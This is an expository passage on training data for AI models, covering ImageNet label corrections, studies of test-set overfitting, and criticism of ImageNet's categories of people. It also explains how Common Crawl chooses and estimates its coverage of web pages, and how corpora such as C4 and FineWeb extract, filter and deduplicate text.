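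| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

*Scored on the new labels, for images with one valid label.

The new scoring lets a model name any valid object, so every model should gain something. The multimodal models gained five to six points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because models trained on ImageNet's own labels learned the mistakes in the training set and got credit for repeating them under the official labels. These models do worst on the images whose labels were wrong, as the last column shows. The correction narrows EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7.

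Volkov and colleagues list several limits. All seven annotators have a European background, and none specializes in wildlife, which even experts have trouble labeling. The models' suggestions may have influenced the annotators, and a wrong definition would affect every image in its category. Volkov and colleagues did not examine the training set, which differs from the validation set, as the canoe example shows. They also did not address ImageNet's offensive categories or the provenance of its pictures.

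### Tests of overfitting and selection

By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models against the same 50,000 images for years. Their scores might therefore have reflected those particular images rather than an ability to recognise objects, a problem called overfitting to the test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this with a new test set, ImageNetV2. They collected 10,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task and instructions.

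Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points for most. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. Their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope above 1 means that the newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. The result is good evidence against the usual form of overfitting, in which later gains are partly illusory. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out a loss that affects all models equally.

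They traced the drop to how they had selected the pictures. Each candidate had a selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the object. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when they chose pictures to match the frequencies of the original validation set, and by 3.2 points when they required a frequency of at least 0.7. It rose by 2.1 points when they took the ten most-selected pictures in each category. All three sets came from the same candidates, and the researchers had removed incorrect labels by hand.

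Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the frequency-matched set to the small number of votes per picture. With about ten workers per picture, seven votes out of ten is only a rough measure of how recognisable a picture is. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one vote, so most were easy to recognise, but the new candidates came straight from searches, and many were poor. A new picture with seven votes was therefore more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet picture with seven votes, so the supposedly matched set was harder.

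Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop came from the new pictures being modestly harder, a change that still affected models scoring over 80% on ImageNet.

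Volkov and colleagues estimate that ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels include at least 436 more errors than they would at ImageNet's own error rate. They counted how often two models agreed with each other but not with the label. The method assumes that the models make shared mistakes equally often on both datasets, which is doubtful if ImageNetV2's pictures are harder.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, asked what ImageNet would look like if nobody had seen the pictures when choosing them. They started from LAION-400M, which has 400 million pictures with accompanying texts from pages in Common Crawl. They kept a picture if its text contained one of a synset's words and was close in meaning to the synset's definition. The comparison with the definition separates pumas from the Puma sportswear brand. This method gave them 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 categories.

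Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on these pictures. The pictures do not seem to be harder in themselves, since CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, did about equally well on both sets. But they are more varied, and in almost two-thirds of the categories they resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's pictures did. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how each set was chosen. The new pictures were chosen by caption, and a caption such as "our dog at the lake" contains little information about pose, lighting or background, so those could vary. ImageNet's were chosen by people who saw the pictures and could favour the typical view of a dog, even without meaning to.

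They supported this explanation in three ways:

- Of the three versions of ImageNetV2, the one with the lowest selection frequency was the most varied and the most like the caption-based set.
- Other researchers had recovered the original Flickr captions for about a third of ImageNet-1k. Some captions fit their category so poorly that around 200 other synsets were closer in meaning, so text alone can't explain why those pictures are in the dataset.
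- When they searched LAION for the captions most similar to the recovered ones, the pictures they got were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the categories.

The comparison is imperfect because LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match their texts, so the content of the pictures had some influence on selection there too. The recovered captions may also be incomplete. But the ImageNetV2 result supports the same conclusion and does not depend on LAION's filtering. ImageNet's makers had asked for variety and got more of it than Caltech 101 had, but the vote that removed wrong pictures also removed many unusual ones.

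### Categories of people

ImageNet-1k has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full 2011 release had 2,832, which held about 8% of its images. These categories came from WordNet, whose nouns for people include insults. In 2009 the team removed categories whose definitions contained words such as "offensive" or "slur". Yang and colleagues, who include several of ImageNet's makers, acknowledge that this missed many offensive categories.

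In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) recount the criticism of ImageNet. In 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on how datasets classify people. They pointed out racial and sexual slurs among the categories, and labels such as "debtor" and "snob" that no photograph can support. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported pornographic images and nude pictures of minors in the dataset, and warned that voyeurs and blackmailers could use such material. Nobody had asked the people in the photographs for consent.

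The maintainers' reply, by Yang and colleagues, dealt mainly with the labels. Twelve graduate students marked a category as unsafe if its name was offensive, or if applying it to someone could cause offence, as with religion or sexual orientation. They marked 1,593 categories, with about 600,000 images. The researchers judged that only 158 of the remaining 1,239 could be recognised by sight. The original voting rule required more agreement for categories that are hard to recognise, such as "philanthropist", but many of them still ended up with pictures.

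The 2021 release keeps only those 158 categories of people and has about a million fewer images than the 2011 release. Some pictures from the deleted categories remain because they also had another label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 of them, including pictures once labelled "cover girl" that are now labelled "G-string".

Luccioni and Crawford mainly object to labelling people from pictures at all, a problem that removing the offensive words doesn't solve. The 158 categories include "friend", "stranger" and "grandma", which describe a relationship to somebody outside the picture. "Rapper" contains only pictures of Black men. Luccioni and Crawford call this automated essentialism because the dataset treats identity as something fixed that a stranger can read from a person's appearance, without the person having a say.

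Yang and colleagues had conceded part of the point, writing that it may not be possible, useful or ethical to infer even a "safe" label from a picture. The objection is convincing for family relations and most social roles, but less so for "scuba diver", which describes what someone is wearing and doing.

The maintainers dealt with faces separately, in a 2022 version of ImageNet-1k. According to Luccioni and Crawford, the maintainers ran a commercial face detector over the images and had people check the results. They found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the images. Only three of the dataset's categories are of people, but voters were told to accept a picture whatever else was in it, and photographs of dogs or musical instruments often include their owners. The maintainers blurred the faces, which makes people harder to identify but doesn't give them a choice about being in the dataset. Models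 lost only a little accuracy as a result of the blurring.

### Which version researchers use

These corrections matter only if people use them. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from a popular public library, all pretrained on some version of the full ImageNet, and recorded which version each had used:

| Version | Models |
|---|---|
| Google's internal copy of the 2011 release, with two added categories | 32 |
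| 2011 release, no longer on ImageNet's website | 24 |
| Microsoft's internal copy of the 2011 release | 6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P, a 2021 version by outside researchers without the smallest categories | 2 |
| Official 2021 release | 1 |

Twenty of the models were recent enough to have used the 2021 release, but only one did. The EVA-02 models, the best of which leads the ReImageNet comparison, used the 2011 release with all 2,832 categories of people. Copies of the 2011 release still circulate on file-sharing sites, so the maintainers could not withdraw it by removing it from their own site. The survey does not cover commercial systems, whose developers rarely disclose such details.

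The mixture also makes models harder to compare, since a difference in accuracy may come partly from a difference in the pretraining data. Volkov and colleagues note that most researchers still use the official validation labels from 2012, although the first full set of corrections came out in 2020. One reason is that scores on the new labels can't be compared with more than a decade of published results on the old ones.

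## How Common Crawl samples the web

C4 is one of many text corpora made from Common Crawl's pages. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) looked at 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that the developers of at least 30 had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl's choice of pages therefore limits what a large share of language models can learn.

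Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. He wanted researchers and small firms to have the kind of web data that only large search companies could then collect. According to Common Crawl, his family's foundation provided almost all of its funding for more than fifteen years. AI companies have since begun to donate, and PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl had three employees when Baack studied it that year.

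Common Crawl has twice changed how it chooses pages, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by its crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023). Until 2012 it ranked pages with PageRank, the link-based score behind Google's search engine, and released data about once a year. From 2013 the search start-up blekko donated its rankings of 140 million websites, so Common Crawl mainly had to fetch the pages. IBM bought blekko in 2015, the donations dwindled, and since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked sites itself.

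### Candidate addresses and the ranking of sites

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, collects the links on them, and fetches the linked pages in turn. It can't follow every link. According to Nagel, an average snapshot of about 3 billion pages contained links to more than 25 billion different addresses. Some websites also publish a sitemap, a list of pages for crawlers to fetch, and a single sitemap can contain up to 2.5 billion addresses.

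Common Crawl keeps a database of candidate addresses, which numbered about 25 billion in August 2023. Before each crawl, it adds about 4 billion links sampled from the previous crawl, about 4 billion addresses from sitemaps, and about 1.5 billion from a one-day scouting crawl that starts at the home pages of 40 million sites. It deletes addresses that it has not come across for 13 months. The database is not public, according to Nagel's reply to Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the organisation's mailing list. Outsiders can look up which pages Common Crawl fetched, but they cannot see the full list of pages it skipped.

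The choice among these addresses depends mainly on a site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach the site by following links from other sites. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it for a site *x* as

H(*x*) = sum of 1 ÷ d(*y*, *x*) over all other sites *y*

where d(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A site one link away adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to *x* adds nothing.

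Suppose the web had five sites. A choir's site links to a blog and a village history site, the blog links to a newspaper, and the newspaper and a museum link to each other.

| Site | Sites with a path to it (number of links) | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Blog (1), museum (1), choir (2) | 1 + 1/1 + 1/2 = 2.50 |
| Museum | Newspaper (1), blog (2), choir (3) | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |
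| Blog | Choir (1) | 1.00 |
| Village history | Choir (1) | 1.00 |
| Choir | None | 0 |

The museum, the blog and the village history site each have one incoming link, but the museum scores higher because its link comes from a site that can be reached from other sites. No other site links to the choir's site, so it scores zero, and a crawler that started elsewhere and only followed links would never find it.

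An older measure, closeness, is 1 divided by the sum of the distances. It works badly on the web because many sites have no path to one another. If those without a path are left out, the newspaper scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25 and the blog scores 1, which is higher only because fewer sites lead to the blog. With harmonic centrality, each additional site that leads to *x* raises its score.

Common Crawl calculates the ranks from the links in three monthly snapshots and uses them to guide the next three. It prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because link spam (networks of sites built to link to one another) distorts it less. Spam still gets through, and in October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages from one spam network, 1.5% of that month's crawl. Common Crawl now limits how many subdomains it crawls on each site and blocks the worst networks.

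### Budgets, the fetch and the published files

Common Crawl limits how many addresses can enter the crawl from each domain and each host. A domain is a registered name such as wikipedia.org, and a host is one named part of it, such as en.wikipedia.org. Higher-ranked domains have higher limits. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for each of the top domains and 1,000 for each domain ranked below 64 million.

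Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked how the crawler picks addresses within these limits, and Nagel replied with the steps:

1. Each address starts with a page score, which depends partly on its domain's rank.
2. The program adds a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page.
3. It subtracts a little for every day since the address last turned up in a link, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit.
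4. It drops addresses below a minimum score, then takes the rest in order of score until the host or domain reaches its limit.

A few high-scoring pages therefore appear in almost every snapshot, while a page deep inside a little-known site may appear only occasionally or never.

The fetch takes about two weeks. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host to avoid overloading it, so it could fetch at most about 242,000 pages from one host in 14 days, too few to copy a site with millions of pages. Baack notes that no snapshot contains all of Wikipedia. At the time of Nagel's slides, the crawler fetched about 3 billion of the 4 billion addresses on a typical list. The other requests failed because the page had gone or moved, the site's robots.txt file blocked access, or the network or one of the crawler's own machines failed.

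Common Crawl publishes the results in three main formats. The sizes are for November 2026, after compression:

| Format | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| WARC (Web ARChive) | The server's full response, including the page's HTML code, with the time and address of the fetch | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT (Web Archive Transformation) | Metadata, such as page titles, links and the descriptions attached to images | 14.26 TiB |
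| WET (WARC Encapsulated Text) | Plain text extracted from the HTML | 6.03 TiB |

The WET files are the easiest to use, but they still contain menus, headers and footers, which corpus builders have to remove. None of the formats includes the images on a page. The crawler cuts files off at 5 MiB, so the end of a very long document is missing. Before March 2025 the limit was 1 MiB, which affects the older snapshots that many corpora use.

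### The November 2026 snapshot

The latest snapshot contains pages fetched between 6 and 19 November 2026 (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The table compares it with the snapshots from November 2025 (Vaughan, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, 2025) and June 2026 (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

| | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
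|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 2.29 billion | 2.10 billion | 2.20 billion |
| Uncompressed size | 378 TiB | 355 TiB | 382 TiB |
| Hosts | 45.2 million | 40.8 million | 41.2 million |
| Domains | 36.8 million | 33.6 million | 34.2 million |
| Addresses not fetched before | 636 million | 479 million | 767.9 million |
| New share | 28% | 23% | 35% |

The new share is the number of addresses that no earlier crawl had fetched, divided by the number of pages. For November 2026 that is 767.9 million ÷ 2.20 billion, or 34.9%. About two-thirds of the snapshot comes from addresses that Common Crawl had fetched before. Some of those pages have changed since, and some of the new addresses lead to old text, for example when a shop reorganises its website. A developer who combines ten snapshots gets much less than ten times as much distinct text as one snapshot contains.

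The snapshot averages 53 pages per host. It is smaller than the snapshots from 2017 to 2023, which according to Baack covered three to five billion addresses each.

### Pages that the archive favours or misses

Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the dataset as a sample of the web and says that the crawler generally takes only part of any website. Staff reject the description of Common Crawl as a copy of the whole internet, which news reports and some AI developers have used. Nobody knows how big the web is. The organisation's director told Baack that it is "practically infinite", since a site can create pages on request, such as an online calendar with a page for every future month.

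Common Crawl's link data gives some idea of how much a snapshot leaves out. The crawls of June to August 2026 contained links among 119.7 million domains, while the November snapshot has pages from 34.2 million, or 29% as many. Not all of the other domains would add useful pages, since some are probably defunct and others are spam.

Ranking by links favours sites that many others link to. Baack points out that this makes sites by digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. A community with few websites has few sites that could link to its pages, however good they are. The largest sites are also underrepresented, according to Common Crawl's statistics page, because many restrict crawlers and because the crawler fetches pages slowly from each host. The snapshot therefore contains only a small part of them.

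The crawler's settings and location probably increase the share of pages in English, which was 46.6% in 2022. The crawler lists English as its preferred language, so a site with several language versions may send the English one. It also runs from a data centre in Virginia, and nearby servers respond faster. In Nagel's measurements, fetching 100 KiB took an average of 0.6 seconds from Canadian sites and 1.8 seconds from Chinese ones. The effect of these factors is hard to estimate because nobody has a reliable figure for the share of English on the whole web.

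The crawler can't reach some other pages, whatever their rank. It can't discover a page that has no public link and no sitemap entry. It also misses pages linked only from Facebook posts, because Facebook blocks it. A Common Crawl staff member told Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, that the crawler never logs in or sends cookies. This excludes private messages, most subscription content and anything else that requires an account.

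The crawler also does not run JavaScript, the code that many pages use to load or hide content in a reader's browser. If a page loads its comments by script, the archived copy has no comments. Some news sites send the whole article and then use a script to cover it with a paywall, so the crawler stores the full text with no sign of the paywall.

### Estimating coverage with an urn

Nobody can count the pages a crawler missed, but the overlap between crawls gives an indirect estimate. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

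With web crawls, the population changes between catches. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, allowed for this in March 2026 with a simple model. An urn contains every address that the crawler could fetch. In each round the crawler draws a share *c* of them at random, which is its coverage. A share α of the addresses then survives to the next round, and new addresses replace the rest. The crawler finds an address again Δt rounds later only if the address has survived that long, which has probability α^Δt, and the crawler happens to draw it, which has probability *c*. The share of one crawl that turns up again is therefore

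*g* = *c* · α^Δt

With *c* = 0.5 and α = 0.8, a later crawl finds 40% of the addresses again after one round and 32% after two. Researchers estimate *c* and α from the measured overlaps by plotting the logarithm of *g* against time, which gives a straight line if the model is right. The slope gives α. Extending the line back to Δt = 0 gives *c*, the overlap two independent crawls would have if they took place at the same moment.

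Paris and colleagues tried this on the German Academic Web, an archive of German university websites. Its crawler starts from about 150 universities twice a year and stops after roughly 100 million records. The points lay close to a straight line, with *c* = 0.46 and α = 0.73 per year. These values mean that each crawl covered a little under half of the addresses within its reach, and that half of all addresses disappeared within about 2.2 years.

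In July 2026, Paris and two colleagues at Common Crawl added a second measurement, the number of distinct addresses found over a run of successive crawls. The two measurements gave different values of *c* and α for both the German archive and Common Crawl, though the values would have matched if all addresses behaved alike. They probably differ because some addresses last longer than others. Long-lived addresses account for most of the overlap between crawls, and short-lived ones for most of the new discoveries.

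The July model therefore divides the urn in two. A persistent core, with share κ, never disappears, and the crawler fetches it every time. The values of *c* and α now describe only the remaining addresses:

*g* = κ + (1 − κ) · *c* · α^Δt

For the German archive, the estimates are κ = 0.06, α = 0.62 and *c* = 0.51. From these one can work out what happens to an average address outside the core:

- Expected lifetime: α ÷ (1 − α) = 0.62 ÷ 0.38 = 1.63 rounds
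- Time fetched: 0.51 × 1.63 = 0.83 rounds
- Hidden time, when the page exists but the crawler misses it: 0.49 × 1.63 = 0.80 rounds

An address outside the core is thus missing from the crawl for about half of its life. The length of a round is less clear. The July paper counts each crawl as a round, and the crawls were six months apart, but the survival rate of 0.62 looks like a yearly rate. The July formula gives an overlap of 24% after two rounds, which is close to the March line's 25% after two years and well below its 34% after one. If a round is a year, the survival rate from one half-yearly crawl to the next is √0.62, or about 0.79, and the average address lasts 3.7 crawls, fetched in 1.9 of them and missing from 1.8.

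For Common Crawl, the researchers counted domains rather than pages. From 51 snapshots between 2020 and 2025, they estimated that κ is about 0.4 and *c* about 0.78. The figure for κ is approximate, partly because their overlap formula uses the core's share of the urn where it should use the core's share of a snapshot, which is larger because the crawler always fetches the core. If 0.4 is really the share of a snapshot, the core is about 34% of the urn. Either way, a third or more of the domains within the crawler's reach appear in essentially every snapshot, so a model trained on several snapshots gets text from those domains repeatedly.

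The urn contains only what the crawler could have fetched under its own rules, and a domain counts as covered if the crawler fetched a single page from it, so the 78% figure does not mean that Common Crawl covers 78% of the web. A crawler with narrower rules could have a higher *c* even with a poorer archive. With these estimates, a snapshot covers 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78, or 87%, of the eligible domains. For the November 2026 snapshot, that implies about 39 million eligible domains, a third of the number in the link data from that summer.

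The estimate of *c* also assumes random draws. A crawler that keeps returning to the same parts of the web produces more overlap, which makes its coverage look higher than it is. α does not distinguish deleted pages from live pages that have dropped off the crawler's list. Because the model tracks addresses rather than text, a news site's home page counts as surviving even if all its text has changed.

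### Crawling for training value

Corpus builders often discard more than 90% of the text they take from a crawl, which suggests fetching more useful pages in the first place. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested a crawler that uses a trained classifier to estimate how useful each page it discovers is as training data. The crawler then follows links from the highest-scoring pages first. This can work because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

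Yu and colleagues simulated the method on 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each crawler collected 20 million pages. The researchers trained a small language model on each set and tested it on 23 tasks. As an upper limit, they also trained a model on pages from the top-scoring tenth of the whole collection. The model trained on the new crawler's pages reached 95% of that model's performance, compared with 78% for pages chosen at random and 70% for pages chosen by their number of incoming links. Letting the link-based crawler fetch twice as many pages and keep the better half raised its result to 83%.

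The researchers estimate that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match theirs, which needs only 21% as many. Including the pages that their crawler fetched and scored but did not use raises the figure to 48%, which still leaves websites with far fewer pages to serve.

In October 2026, Ostendorff proposed a less resource-intensive method from within Common Crawl. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them, and then fetching more from the hosts with the best samples. About half of the variation in page scores is between hosts rather than within them, so three pages give a fair indication of how the rest will score. In simulations with small budgets, this method collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, but the advantage fell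 to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling more deeply on hosts with high harmonic centrality was hardly better than crawling all hosts to the same depth.

Ostendorff also examined a real snapshot from early 2024. The share of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to the quality of those pages (correlation −0.08). He estimates that the crawler left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched, many of them on news sites and in scholarly repositories, although their addresses were in the database. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, which nobody has checked.

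Both studies are simulations on pages that other crawlers had already collected, and Ostendorff did not train any models. A bigger problem is that "quality" here means a classifier's score, and different classifiers can score the same page very differently. The one that Yu and colleagues used gives the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005, while one of NVIDIA's favours English. Crawlers guided by these two classifiers would build very different archives. Skipping a page during a crawl is also harder to undo than filtering it out later, because the page may have disappeared by the time anyone looks for it. Common Crawl also has users who need pages that an AI developer would throw away. Its director gave Baack the example of a researcher measuring hate speech.

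AI companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. They publish the crawlers' names so that website owners can set rules for them in robots.txt. The companies have published little about how the crawlers choose pages or how much of the collected text is used for training, so outsiders can't compare these crawlers with Common Crawl.

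## How crawled pages are turned into a text corpus

To turn a Common Crawl snapshot into a corpus, builders extract the text of each page, select the languages they want, remove duplicates and discard pages they consider low quality. C4's builders did almost all of this with fixed rules simple enough to apply by hand.

### One page through C4's rules

Raffel and colleagues started from Common Crawl's plain-text WET files of April 2019. Suppose those files included this invented page from a poultry keeper's website, with 100 words on ten lines:

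| Line | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Home · Our hens · Shop · Contact | Dropped: no end punctuation |
| Keeping hens through the winter | Dropped: no end punctuation |
| Please enable Javascript to view the photo gallery. | Dropped: contains "Javascript" |
| Hens cope with cold better than with damp. Ours have come through nights of minus ten without harm. A wet, draughty coop makes them ill. | Kept |
| What each bird needs every day: | Dropped: no end punctuation |
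| 120 g of pellets | Dropped: no end punctuation |
| fresh water, checked twice | Dropped: no end punctuation |
| Laying slows in November because the days are short. A lamp on a timer will keep them going, but we let ours rest. | Kept |
| Good luck! | Dropped: fewer than three words |
| All prices include tax. Orders placed before noon leave the same day. Returns are free within thirty days. | Kept for now |

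Eight sentences remain, so the page passes the next rule, which removes pages with fewer than five. Three more rules remove a whole page for a single match:

- the phrase "lorem ipsum", which begins the dummy Latin that designers put on unfinished pages
- a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose
- any word on a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words"

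The hen page contains none of these. If it had included advice on telling the sex of a chick, the filter would have removed the whole page, because "sex" is on the blocklist. The page also passes the language test, which requires the program langdetect to give it at least a 0.99 probability of being English.

The last rule looks for any run of three sentences that occurs more than once in the corpus and deletes all copies but one. The line about prices and returns appears on every page of the website's shop, so this copy probably goes. This is what survives, 48 words out of 100:

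Hens cope with cold better than with damp. Ours have come through nights of minus ten without harm, but a wet, draughty coop makes them ill. Laying slows in November because the days are short. A lamp on a timer will keep them laying, but we let ours rest.

The result is the clean English prose that Raffel and colleagues wanted, but the page has lost its title and feeding instructions because people rarely end headings and list items with a full stop. A programming tutorial would probably have disappeared completely.

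Raffel and colleagues list the blocklist before the placeholder and code rules but do not state the order in which their program applied them. The order makes no difference to the hen page, but it can affect others. If a listed word occurs only in a menu, the program keeps the page if it deletes the menu before it checks the blocklist.

Running Google's scripts to recreate the corpus cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues published copies at three levels of filtering with their 2021 paper, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

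| Version | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages classed as English, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,270 |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |

The filters other than the blocklist removed 86% of the tokens but only 64% of the documents, because they also shortened the pages they kept. The blocklist then removed about 30 million documents with 42 billion tokens. These documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times C4's average, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

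C4 contains 365 million documents, each the text from one web address, according to a table by Dodge and colleagues. Their introduction instead gives 365 million as the number of domains, which must be a mistake, because even the November 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl has pages from only 34.2 million domains.

Later corpus builders have kept C4's general approach but replaced most of its rules. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, a guide to building similar corpora, lists the steps in order: extracting text and identifying its language, removing duplicates, classifying text by quality, and generating synthetic text.

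### Extracting text from HTML

Most newer corpora are built from the original HTML rather than the WET files. Their makers run an extractor, a program that separates a page's main text from its menus, advertisements and footers. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these programs. jusText, used for Nemotron-CC, cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, share of links and share of common words such as "the" and "of". A paragraph usually has few links and many common words, while a menu has the opposite. trafilatura, used for FineWeb, also tries to keep lists, tables and comments. resiliparse applies simple, fast rules to the HTML tags. It produced the text for DCLM, a 2024 corpus from a large group of universities and companies that set up a common test of filtering methods.

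The choice of extractor changes how much text a builder gets. In *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's researchers ran two extractors on 13 snapshots, then counted the tokens left after deduplication and how many of those were on pages that a trained classifier rated high-quality.

| Extractor | Further filtering | All tokens | High-quality tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | Fixed rules and a perplexity filter | 994 billion | 80 billion |
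| jusText | Fixed rules and a perplexity filter | 1,380 billion | 104 billion |
| jusText | None | 1,804 billion | 127 billion |

Switching to jusText raised the amount of high-quality text by 29%, and also removing the filters brought the total gain to 57%. The share of high-quality text stayed at 7 to 8% in both cases, so the gain came from keeping more text overall.

Li and colleagues got a different ranking when they applied DCLM's filters after extraction. In their medium-sized test, jusText yielded 124 billion tokens, trafilatura 135 billion and resiliparse 193 billion. Which extractor yields the most tokens therefore depends on the filters applied afterward.

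The choice of extractor also affected which pages survived DCLM's filters. A filter works on the extracted text, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another that leaves its menu in. Of the pages that survived with at least one of the three extractors, only 39% survived with more than one. By combining the pages that survived with any of the three, Li and colleagues raised the number of tokens by up to 71%, or 58% after another round of deduplication.

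Errors at this stage are permanent unless someone returns to the HTML. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from resiliparse. In a table about a small jet, one row listed the country, year of first flight, number built, number in service, crew and passengers as "USA 2002 225 225 2 8 - 12". Resiliparse ran the values together as "USA200222522528 - 12". From a news page, it extracted a list of trending headlines and left out the article. According to Li and colleagues, jusText generally removes tables, while trafilatura keeps them but sometimes loses the contents of cells.

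### Identifying the language

Language-identification programs mostly compare a page's short letter sequences with those typical of each language. They are fast and work well on ordinary paragraphs, but they are less reliable on pages that contain little except names and numbers. A page that alternates between English and Welsh paragraphs has no single correct language label.

C4's threshold of 0.99 excludes most such pages. Su and colleagues accepted pages as English at a score of 0.3 from fastText, a text classifier that can recognise 176 languages, though they also ran a second program. The two thresholds apply to different programs, so they are not directly comparable, but 0.3 lets through many more doubtful pages.

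A high score from a language filter is not evidence that the text makes sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) follows pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages. Nepenthes generates the text by choosing each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones. One such page, containing the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", got into FineWeb, whose language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985.

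The researchers found only that one page among more than 443 million FineWeb documents, although Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in the same two crawls. When they ran maze pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, the filters together removed all but 3%. The language filter alone would have accepted the page that reached FineWeb.

### Finding near-duplicates

C4's last rule catches only passages that match exactly. Two newspapers may publish the same agency story with small changes, and two product pages may differ only in the colour of a shirt. To find such near-duplicates, builders usually measure Jaccard similarity. They list every short word sequence in each document, then divide the number of sequences that both documents contain by the number that occur in at least one:

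J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|

FineWeb's builders compare pages using sequences of five words. "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon every day" contains five such sequences. If another page has "weekday" in place of "day", the two versions share four of six distinct sequences, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If the other page instead has "pier" in place of "harbour", the similarity is zero, because "harbour" is in all five sequences. One changed word matters much less on a long page. Two 500-word pages that differ by one word in the middle typically have a similarity of 0.98.

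Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, since C4 alone has about 67 million billion pairs. A method called MinHash avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. To produce each number, a hash function assigns every word sequence in the document a value that is effectively random but always the same for that sequence, and the program keeps the smallest value. Among all the distinct sequences in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest value. The two documents have the same minimum only if that sequence occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*.

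One match proves little, so FineWeb's builders repeat this with 112 hash functions and divide the results into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The program can group documents with identical bands, without comparing every pair. For *b* bands of *r* numbers, the probability of a match follows in four steps:

1. All *r* numbers in a given band agree with probability *s*^*r*.
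2. At least one of them differs with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
3. Every one of the *b* bands contains a difference with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

For two documents with a similarity of 0.75, a band agrees with probability 0.75^8, or 0.100. All 14 bands fail with probability 0.900^14, or 0.228, so the program finds the pair about 77% of the time. Other similarities give these results:

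| Similarity | Probability that FineWeb's setting finds the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.9 | More than 99.9% |

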